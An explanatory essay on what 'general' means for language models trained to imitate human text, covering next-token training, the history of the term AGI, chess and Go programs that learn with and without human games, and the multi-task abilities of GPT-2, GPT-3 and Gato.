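# What "general" means for a language model trained to imitate human text

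## How a language model is trained, and what "narrow" and "general" have meant

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by predicting a piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. People use such models to translate, summarise, answer questions and write software. Computer scientists have long called a program "narrow" if it does one job, such as playing chess, and have kept "general" for programs with a range of abilities closer to a human's. Neither word clearly fits language models, because their first training task is a single job, yet people use them for a range of others with no obvious limit.

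In September 2026, OpenAI said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might have arrived, or might be about to arrive, with its model Astra. The journalist Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term had by then influenced where trillions of dollars were invested, while its meaning shifted.

### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of an imagined model with a vocabulary of four words. After the opening "So long and thanks for", it gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model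 again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the most likely next word is "the", at 0.77. Claude Shannon suggested sampling text from a statistical model in 1948. The simplest models of this kind use the previous one or two words to predict the next, while a large language model can use tens of thousands.

Training needs a network, whose predictions are poor at first, and a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Nobody has to label anything, because the right answer at each position is simply the token that comes next. At each position the model produces its probabilities, and the training program looks up the true next token and computes the loss, a number for how far off the prediction was:

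loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the true next token)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the true token a probability of 0.5, 2.30 if it gave 0.1, and 4.61 if it gave 0.01. It is zero only if the model gave the true token a probability of 1. The probabilities of the wrong tokens do not appear in the formula, but they matter indirectly because all the probabilities must sum to one. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains that raising the true token's probability therefore lowers the total left for the others.

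The program averages the loss over many positions. It then calculates which small change to each of the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) would reduce that average, and makes those changes. This procedure is called gradient descent. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) compares it to repeatedly stepping down the steepest slope of a landscape, where each point is one possible setting of the weights and the height is the loss.

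During this training, the model bases each prediction on the real text that comes before it, regardless of what it predicted earlier. Engineers call this teacher forcing. The model therefore continues only passages from the training collection during this training, but in use it also continues its own output, including any mistakes.

### In what sense this is imitation

Suppose a phrase occurs ten times in the training text, followed by "tea" seven times and "coffee" three times. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 and "coffee" 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 over the ten cases, the lowest that any split can achieve. A more confident model, at 0.9 and 0.1, has a loss of 0.76, and an even split has a loss of 0.69.

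The same holds for every string of tokens. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states that a model that could represent any function would reach the lowest possible loss by reproducing exactly the frequencies with which each token follows each string in its training data. Imitation here means matching those frequencies, whether or not what people wrote was true or wise, so the model would repeat errors as often as they appear in the data.

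Training of this kind has an older name in machine learning, behavioural cloning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's choices from records of them. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper on ordering jobs, defines the usual loss for behavioural cloning as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the program gives to the expert's action in a given state. This is the same formula as the language model's loss if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The "expert" is then everyone whose writing is in the collection, including both careless and learned writers.

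The frequency result describes an ideal limit, and real models fall somewhat short of it. A passage of a few hundred words usually occurs in the training data once or not at all. If it never occurred, the network has no frequencies to copy and has to extrapolate from other passages.

The task of predicting human text does not seem to cap a model at the ability of the people who wrote it. The AI-risk writer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that the difficulty of predicting internet text is not limited by the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. For example, a web page might list the product of two large prime numbers and then the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but predicting them from the product requires factoring it, which is far harder. We can conclude much less about any actual model, because a network can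 stop well short of the lowest possible loss, and failing on the rare page of prime factors barely raises its average loss.

People also draw conclusions from the training task about what goes on inside the trained network ("it just predicts the next word"). The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this inference in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He points out that evolution selected human beings for reproduction, yet someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. He also cites researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who examined how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents character counts as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves, a very different process from looking up which token tends to follow which. This is only one small mechanism in one model, but it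 shows that a narrow training task can produce complex machinery. It does not show how broad the resulting abilities are.

### What happens after the first stage

A network trained only to predict the next token is called a base model. When given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, because people also write lists of questions. Developers therefore train the model further to follow instructions and succeed at tasks, which is called post-training.

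Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into two stages. In the first, instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with correct responses, using the same loss as before. This is still imitation, but of a much more select set of examples. In the second, people usually compare two continuations and mark one as better, and developers train the model to produce the preferred kind, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results. "Imitation" no longer describes this stage well, because the model generates its own text and receives a score for it, and there need not be a true next token for it to match.

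*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* relies on a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which suggests that the common post-training methods mostly make a model more likely to give a useful answer on the first try, when the base model could already have reached that answer given many tries. If that is right, most of a model's breadth comes from the imitation stage. But the evidence is from 2025, and outsiders would struggle to repeat the test on the leading models of 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the newsletter item *Behold Mythos!* listed its size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

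Anthropic has made public a little about how it trained Claude Fable 5.1. The model's system card (the technical document that accompanies a release), from September 2026, describes a first stage, which the company calls pretraining, followed by post-training "aimed at making it an assistant" with particular values. The training mix included synthetic data generated by other models, so even the text to be imitated is no longer all human. "Trained to imitate human text" is a fair rough description of how such a model begins, but it describes the finished model poorly.

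The vocabulary has not kept up with changes in training. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) adopts an earlier definition under which a language model is a network trained only to predict strings. Fable 5.1 doesn't meet that definition, but Anthropic calls it a large language model, as nearly everyone would. Rapaport also distinguishes a model from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, but sets the distinction aside for convenience. The distinction matters for generality because the software around a model, often called a harness, can supply a calculator, a memory or a web browser. A claim that "the model" can do something may therefore be a claim about the model and its harness together.

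### Where "artificial general intelligence" came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off arms races too fast for anyone to stop. The term referred to machines at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a person's intelligence. The paper's examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. Such a system need not be conscious or have any competence its work does not require.

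By this definition, a machine is general if it can take a person's place. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) retells the history but quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes the definition look more like a theory of mind than it was.

Gubrud's phrase did not spread. The AI researcher Shane Legg, later a cofounder of DeepMind and a coauthor of the 2026 paper, came up with it independently. Burnell and colleagues date this to 2001, while Ben Goertzel remembers "2002 or so". Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with broad capabilities, provisionally titled "Real AI", a title bound to annoy people. He emailed friends to ask for a better one, and Legg's suggestion was the least bad.

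The obvious alternative to "general" was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using, but philosophers already used that phrase for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Its opposite, "weak AI", also seemed needlessly rude to the builders of existing systems. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, was strong at chess but could do nothing else, and "general" described what it lacked.

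The book defined AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could handle "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and learn to deal with problems unknown to them when they were built. Unlike Gubrud's definition, it set no human standard of performance, and instead required variety and the ability to learn new problems. A system that handled many kinds of problems clumsily might meet much of the book's definition while falling far short of Gubrud's.

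The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, recalls that the word "general" became popular among researchers who thought their field had shrunk to mastering single tasks, such as games, and who wanted to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the word as "a pejorative", since it implied that everyone else's work was frivolous. She adds that many of those narrow projects later helped the field along. "Narrow" has therefore carried some disapproval from early on, which is a reason to define it plainly. A narrow system performs one task or a small fixed set of tasks, however well.

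Nobody involved thought an intelligence could be completely general. Goertzel wrote that every real intelligence will be better at some kinds of problem than others, and that the useful comparison is between more and less general systems. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people, because different problems call for abilities that can conflict. Generality can be measured only on Goertzel's milder view, which also led him to distinguish, in a paper for a 2010 conference, how general an intelligence is from how much of it there is.

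### Breadth and level

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, illustrates that separation with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The first large language models could barely put a sentence together, yet people could ask them about anything. As Musser reports the argument, level of intelligence is independent of generality, so AGI came with the first machines that had language. Agüera y Arcas grants that predicting the next word is as specific a task as playing chess, but considers it special because doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world.

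We can call the two dimensions breadth and level. Level is how well a system performs a given task, usually in comparison with people. Breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches a stated standard, so it depends on which standard is chosen. An early language model that can produce a few relevant sentences on a thousand topics is very broad if the standard is saying something relevant, but its breadth may be close to zero if the standard is work a professional would accept. The calculator's breadth is equally tiny under either standard. The two dimensions are therefore independent only once the standard is fixed, and Agüera y Arcas's verdict on the early models depends on setting it low.

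Much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived depends on this choice. Burnell and colleagues want systems to be both highly capable and highly general, judged against human performance on both. A 2023 Google DeepMind scheme had already given each its own scale. After using Astra, Goertzel complained to Musser that it only did faster what Goertzel could already do unaided, and that it lacked a creative spark. Both complaints are about its level of skill. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects instead to how systems acquire their abilities. He thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet first, a test that a model could fail however broad or skilled it was.

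Does a system that began by predicting human text become general by imitating it, or does its breadth come from something else? And how skilled must a broad system be before "general" is the right word?

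## Chess programs: imitation without generality

Chess and Go help to separate imitation from generality, because people have built strong programs for both games with and without human examples to copy. All of these programs are narrow, including several recent chess models that learned the same way a language model does, by predicting the next token in human records. So imitation alone does not produce breadth. These chess models also let us test whether a program that copies people can play better than those people do.

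### Deep Blue: search without imitation

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in a six-game match in May 1997. It worked mainly by search. Such a program tries its legal moves, then the replies to each, and so on to some depth. It scores the resulting positions with a formula for material, pawn structure, king safety and similar features. Then it works back from the scores to choose a move, assuming that each side will play its best move. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put the machine's speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two.

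Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of Deep Blue's builders, credit its win to a chip made for chess search, massive parallel computing, extra depth on selected lines, a complex scoring formula and a database of grandmaster games. Together these make a system that is useful only for chess. The scoring formula, for example, measures king safety, which has no counterpart in Go or tax law. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) observed in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that people cannot adapt such engines to other problems "without significant human effort".

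### AlphaGo and AlphaZero: with human games and without

A Go player has about 250 legal moves to choose from, compared with about 35 in chess, so search alone is much less effective. DeepMind therefore began its program AlphaGo with imitation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move. It was right 57.0% of the time on positions it had not seen, up from the previous best of 44.4%.

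They then trained a copy of this network to win games against earlier versions of itself. The new network beat the imitator in more than 80% of their games. But the imitator was better at suggesting moves for AlphaGo's search to examine. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while training to win concentrates on the single best one. A later version of AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

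Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with random moves and played itself, using search to find better moves than the network would have picked alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict both the moves the search chose and the winner of each game, which made the next round of search stronger. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

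They also trained a second network with the same architecture to predict expert human moves. It predicted those moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, and it lost none of their 100 games. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

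The word "general" in the title of the AlphaZero paper describes the learning algorithm. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Each trained player is as narrow as Deep Blue, so Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme classifies AlphaZero as superhuman but narrow. Current language models are more general. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) points out that a single model can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents.

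### Chess models trained like language models

Chess offers a direct test of whether the difference lies in learning from people. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a GPT, the standard type of language model, from scratch on 16 million games that people played on the website Lichess. The model learned to predict the next character in game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

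The larger of Karvonen's two models made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It won 64% of its games against Stockfish's weakest setting, which Karvonen puts at roughly 1300 Elo (a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four). In a sample of 100 games, every game had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model was not just repeating games it was trained on.

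Karvonen also found that the network keeps track of the board. A linear formula applied to the network's internal activity identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy. Karvonen then erased a piece from this internal board while leaving the text of the game unchanged. With the edit, 92% of the model's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41% without it. The internal board therefore affects which move the model makes.

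Even so, the model can only continue a game of chess. Its vocabulary is the 32 characters used in game records, which do not cover the alphabet. It has the architecture and training task of a language model, but its data lacks the variety of human writing, which deals with nearly everything people do. A network that predicts human writing well has to learn something about law, cooking and chess, while one that predicts chess records has to learn only chess and the habits of the people who play it.

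Some developers want chess programs to copy human players' habits. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces Maia-3, a transformer (the architecture behind GPT) trained on Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025. Given a position and the players' ratings, it predicts the move the person made, good or bad, which is useful for tutoring and for human-like opponents.

### Can a copy outplay the players it copies?

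An imitator is not generally expected to outperform its expert, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). It can easily do worse. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes ten chess language models, each specialised on the games of one grandmaster. They scored between 57.8 and 65.6 out of 100 against Stockfish's weakest setting, which a real grandmaster would beat almost every time. The models trained on the fewest games scored lowest.

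A stronger teacher can produce a much stronger copy. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves. The model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess without doing any search while playing.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model trained on the games of weak chess players could play better than they did. They used about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023 and trained models with 50 million parameters on the moves and results. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three settings, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

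Zhang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature from 0.001 to 1.5. This setting controls how strongly a program favours the likelier options when it draws from a model's probabilities. The program usually raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are unchanged. Near zero, the program almost always takes the most probable move.

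At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, though a separate estimate for the first was closer to 1450. So a model trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below played more than 400 points above that cap. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared. The model capped at 1500 did not play above its cap at any temperature.

If 60% of players find the best move in a position and 40% choose the same worse one, a model that matches these frequencies and samples at a temperature of 1 finds the best move 60% of the time. That rises to 69% at a temperature of 0.5, 98% at 0.1, and practically 100% at 0.001. If a game depends on five such positions, sampling at a temperature of 1 gets all five right in about 8% of games, while always choosing the most common move gets all five right in every game.

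In effect the model holds a vote among the players. Lowering the temperature is essential in the setting that Zhang and colleagues analyse, where every player contributes equally to every position. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 simply reproduces the average player:

model's expected score = average of the players' expected scores ≤ the best player's expected score

An average cannot exceed its largest value, so this imitator can at most equal the best player. An imitator that always picks the most common move can play better than the best player because it ignores the minority's choices.

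The games fit this account. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature raised the 1000-capped model's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by over 5 points in some positions. Lowering it helped most where a weak player might lose the game with one blunder. They found a similar benefit outside chess, when existing language models answered reading-comprehension questions at low temperatures.

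Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of variety in the moves. A player rated 1000 may play much like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, which a vote removes, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. In positions common enough to compare, moves did vary less in the data capped at 1500 than in the data with lower caps, but that is a pattern across three datasets. Another possibility is that networks with 50 million parameters, playing from text alone, stall around 1500 regardless of whose games they imitate. Karvonen's model was that size and trained on games whose average rating was 1690, yet Karvonen judged it weaker than the players in its data. All of Zhang and colleagues' chess models are also that size, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

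### When most players make the same mistake

Voting only helps if people make different mistakes. Suppose 70% of players fall for the same trap. A model that samples moves as often as players choose them avoids the trap 30% of the time. If the temperature is so low that the model always picks the most common move, it falls for the trap every time and does worse than the average player.

People do share mistakes in chess. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) examined Maia, an earlier model trained on human games, for biases that other researchers had documented in people, and found most of them. For example, people tend to overlook moves on the edges of the board, and Maia suggested such moves less often than Leela, a program that learned by self-play. But Maia showed no sign of the human bias against moving pieces backwards.

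*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to *Transcendence*, addresses this problem and is also relevant to breadth. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places, generated text about it from simulated experts with known gaps in their knowledge, and trained language models on that text. They first made the experts' errors independent. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. The right answer doesn't need a majority, because about 20 experts agree on it while the other 80 give many different wrong answers.

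They then gave each expert a specialism. If experts write mostly about what they know, the right answer to a legal question is the most common one in the data, even if most people have it wrong, because lawyers wrote most of the text about law. With enough experts, models reached almost perfect accuracy when each expert knew a tenth of the facts, or even a hundredth. The result depends on people keeping largely to their own subjects, which real writers do only up to a point. It could still explain how a model gains breadth by imitation. The model copies cryptographers on cryptography and lawyers on law, and ends up with a wider range than either. A collection of chess games contains much less specialization, though *Mixture of Masters* made a modest gain of up to three points by choosing among its grandmaster models according to the position instead of averaging them.

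Combining knowledge from different experts proved harder. Suppose one expert knows where a person was born and another knows who governs that town. To say who governs the person's birthplace, a model trained on both experts has to join two facts that no single expert in its data knew. Abreu and colleagues' model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. Zhang and colleagues describe the chess result as the removal of errors, not as evidence of new abstract reasoning.

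### Does human data set a limit?

Yudkowsky has an argument that applies beyond voting. A text can be harder to predict than to write, as the example of the prime factors showed, and his post gives more everyday cases. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in nature, which its authors may not have foreseen. An essay may have taken days to polish, but the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. Predicting mistakes also takes skill, and an actress who can guess which errors you will make and perform them need not be as error-prone as you are.

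Some evidence of this kind of hidden ability comes from chess. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the larger model's win rate against Stockfish's weakest setting fell from about 70% to 16.7%. Karvonen then isolated the pattern of internal activity that separates games by strong players from games by weak ones, and added it to the network as it played, which raised the win rate to 43.2%. One explanation Karvonen offers is that a game full of random moves looks like the work of beginners, so the model had been predicting beginners' moves. The same change added less than three percentage points from the normal starting position, so there was not much more ability to uncover.

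*Playing Dumb* (2026) studies role-playing in Maia-2, a single transformer that predicts the moves of players in eleven rating bands. The paper varies only the rating given to the model, keeping the position and weights fixed. A weak move at the lowest rating is therefore little evidence of what the same network would play at the highest.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected to its claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". One pointed out that being human has no standard one has to meet, and that predicting text well enough to function like a person is very different from predicting it perfectly. Others added that almost any task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, leaves room for superhuman performance. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky then replaced his claim with a more modest one, that being human is not enough to solve the prediction task.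 The modest claim seems right, though it is about the task and not how well a real network does it.

Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, grant that imitation gave language models their generality. They also grant that game-playing agents like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world. But they argue that imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence in many important areas, because human data don't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might explain them by Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making hypotheses and testing them against the world.

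They see a similar limit in post-training that relies on people to judge a model's answers, because the model cannot discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They want systems that act, observe the consequences and learn from rewards in the environment, such as exam results or the measured strength of a material. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

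Yudkowsky's side can answer the example of the ancient physicist by pointing out that the record contains observations as well as theories. The post quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's view that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes behind it. A good enough predictor of old astronomical tables might therefore need better astronomy than their compilers had. Silver and Sutton can reply that some questions need an experiment nobody has yet done. Scott Alexander observes in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that people are predictors too, of what they will sense next, but what they sense depends partly on what they choose to do, whereas a model in its first stage of training has no control over the text it receives.

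Neither side's claim is easy to test on current language models, because developers no longer rely on imitation alone. Silver and Sutton note that models already owe much of their coding skill to running code and seeing the results. Language models proved long-standing conjectures in 2026, but those proofs refute only the strong claim that no system that starts from human data can pass the ceiling, and do not show that imitation alone would have been enough.

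Sutton has since criticized synthetic text, another way of stretching human data. AI companies use it partly because public human writing is running short. The Next Web reported his criticism in August 2026 in *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data is ‘a big mistake’*. The article cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that these companies will have used all public human writing, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032.

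Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to do without human data by scaling up reinforcement learning with no pretraining on human text, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. If that produced a system as broad as a language model, it would show that imitation is not the only route to generality. However, Sequoia is an investor, and its page describes what the company hopes to do. AlphaZero played only three games, a much narrower range than the subjects people write about.

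## GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gato: two ways to perform many tasks

Human writing covers many subjects and includes examples of completed tasks. Web pages print translations beside their originals, summaries below articles, and answers under questions. A model that predicts such pages well has to produce the translation, summary or answer, even though nobody trained it specifically for that task. OpenAI tested this idea with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. In 2022 DeepMind instead trained a single network, Gato, on hundreds of tasks chosen by its engineers. GPT-3 could attempt tasks its developers had never thought of, while Gato usually needed more training before it could attempt a new task.

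### How one training task contains others

Before GPT-2, developers who wanted a program to translate or summarise collected thousands of examples of that task and trained it on them. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described the resulting systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*.

A system for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A system for many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task), because a user could want the same English sentence translated, corrected or answered. Some researchers built the task into the structure of the network, but words can specify it just as well. For example, the instruction "translate to French", an English sentence and its French translation can be written as one string of text, and a language model already estimates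 how such a string continues.

When a text gives an English sentence followed by its French translation, the loss for translation is the ordinary next-token loss, counted only over the French words. A model with the lowest possible loss on all text would therefore also have the lowest possible loss on the translations within it. Real models don't reach that minimum, and web pages rarely present translations so neatly, but they do contain demonstrations. On one page in GPT-2's training data, a speaker who hates the word "perfume" says it is somewhat better in French, as "parfum", and predicting that last word requires a little French.

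### GPT-2: many tasks, mostly done badly

The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, also called weights. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. The researchers looked for pages worth reading by following links from the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from users.

They then tested the model on standard language tasks without training it on any of them. To request a summary, for example, they added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. The summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human-written ones, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the "TL;DR:", the score fell by 6.4 points, so adding it did prompt the model to summarize.

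GPT-2 did best at answering questions about a passage, scoring 55 compared with 89 for people. This score matched or beat three of four comparison systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. But Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often used shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage. It answered 4.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly. It translated French into English poorly, scoring 11.5 against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. Even this score surprised the researchers, because they had tried to remove all foreign-language pages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

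They judged the model "still far from use-able" in practice. GPT-2 was broad only if a recognisable attempt at a task was enough.

### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used GPT-3 to study in-context learning, in which a model does a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

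Suppose a prompt reads "spoon: north, hammer: south, ladle: north, chisel: south, whisk:". The natural continuation is "north". No convention assigns kitchen tools to the north, so the model can't have memorised the answer. It has to infer from the four examples that kitchen tools are labelled "north" and workshop tools "south", then apply that rule to the whisk. If someone swaps the labels in the prompt, the same weights should give "south". Both times, the model is only predicting the next token, as it did in training.

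Brown and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt: an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one example (one-shot), and as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). These are some of GPT-3's scores, in per cent correct:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
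| Analogies from a US college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Removing stray characters from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The analogies score compares well with the college applicants' average of 57%. The word puzzles are better evidence of learning from the prompt, because GPT-3 could hardly do them from an instruction alone and such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web. GPT-3 never learned to reverse a word, however many examples the prompt contained. Letter puzzles are hard for a model that processes text as tokens, which are often most of a word long.

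GPT-3's arithmetic became less accurate as the numbers grew. With examples in the prompt, it added two-digit numbers perfectly, three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time and five-digit numbers correctly about 10% of the time. Few of the three-digit answers could have been copied from the training data, because a search found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems there. GPT-3 also did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

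In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed an explanation for why a larger model would learn better from its prompt. A network can begin by memorising sums, which is easy, but web text contains far too many to store. At some point the most compact way to predict them all is to do addition. The same reasoning applies to tasks in general. Text contains so many small tasks, each a little different, that a general method for picking up a pattern from the preceding text works better than a collection of separate tricks. On this account, GPT-2 was too small, or trained too briefly, to learn such a method.

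Brown and colleagues were more cautious, and meant the term "in-context learning" to leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The whisk example involves some of both, since the model's training already covered kitchens and workshops and it learns only the labels from the prompt.

### Gato: 604 tasks from a list

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a network with 1.2 billion parameters that played Atari video games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. The engineers turned all its data into tokens. For instance, a button press became a whole number, and the force on a robot's joint became one of 1,024 levels. Gato then learned to predict the next piece of text or the next action, with the same loss that language models use. Like GPT-2 and GPT-3, Gato learned by imitation,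 but most of its data came from specialist programs that had each learned one task by reinforcement learning.

DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of them, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a specialist in the task scores 100. It matched or beat the average human player at 23 Atari games. A network of the same size that trained only on Atari beat the average player at 44, so Gato's breadth made it somewhat worse at Atari. Gato's replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

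Gato also took prompts, in the form of a recorded demonstration at the start that showed it which of its tasks to perform. In principle a demonstration could also have taught it a new task, but Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for a useful demonstration of anything unfamiliar. Reed and colleagues instead taught it new tasks by changing its weights. They left four tasks out of the training of a smaller version of Gato, then trained it on examples of each. Its earlier training helped with three of them, but on the fourth, a boxing game, a network trained from scratch did better.

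In Gato's training data, the robot arm always stacked a red block on a blue one. To teach it to stack blue on green, people recorded 500 demonstrations over nearly three hours. After training on these and some simulated examples, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on the recorded demonstrations. Gato's broad training made the new skill much easier to learn, but it still needed hundreds of demonstrations, while GPT-3 could pick up a word puzzle from a page of examples. Part of that difference is due to the tasks, because a word puzzle takes a few tokens to demonstrate and a robot's movements take thousands.

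Developers have since combined the two approaches. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) notes that training such agents from scratch takes so much computing that researchers now build on models others have already trained. For example, *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) starts from a language model that also accepts images and trains it further on robot control, video games and software use. The resulting agent picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated rooms 83% of the time.

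### Is a long list of tasks still narrow?

In 2023 Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, list five ways in which the language models of the time were general:

- **Topics:** they had trained on anything people write about online.
- **Tasks:** they could answer questions, summarise, translate, explain and so on.
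- **Modalities:** some handled images and sound, and in principle a model could handle any sensor or motor.
- **Languages:** they could converse in dozens, and translate between pairs for which they had seen no translations.
- **Instructability:** they could learn a task from the prompt.

Gato performed many tasks and handled more modalities than most language models. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that training on many tasks still produces only narrow intelligence, because the system stays within what its engineers had in mind. They consider in-context learning the decisive ability, since it extends a model's range to "anything that can be described". The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), similarly says that landmark systems from the Perceptron to AlphaFold each had a particular purpose.

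Gato's set of tasks was fixed but large, so "narrow" is a harsh word for it. GPT-3's users, by contrast, could describe any task they liked, including ones the model would fail, such as reversing a word. In-context learning removes the limit on what people can request, but a model's breadth depends on which tasks it performs to a stated standard.

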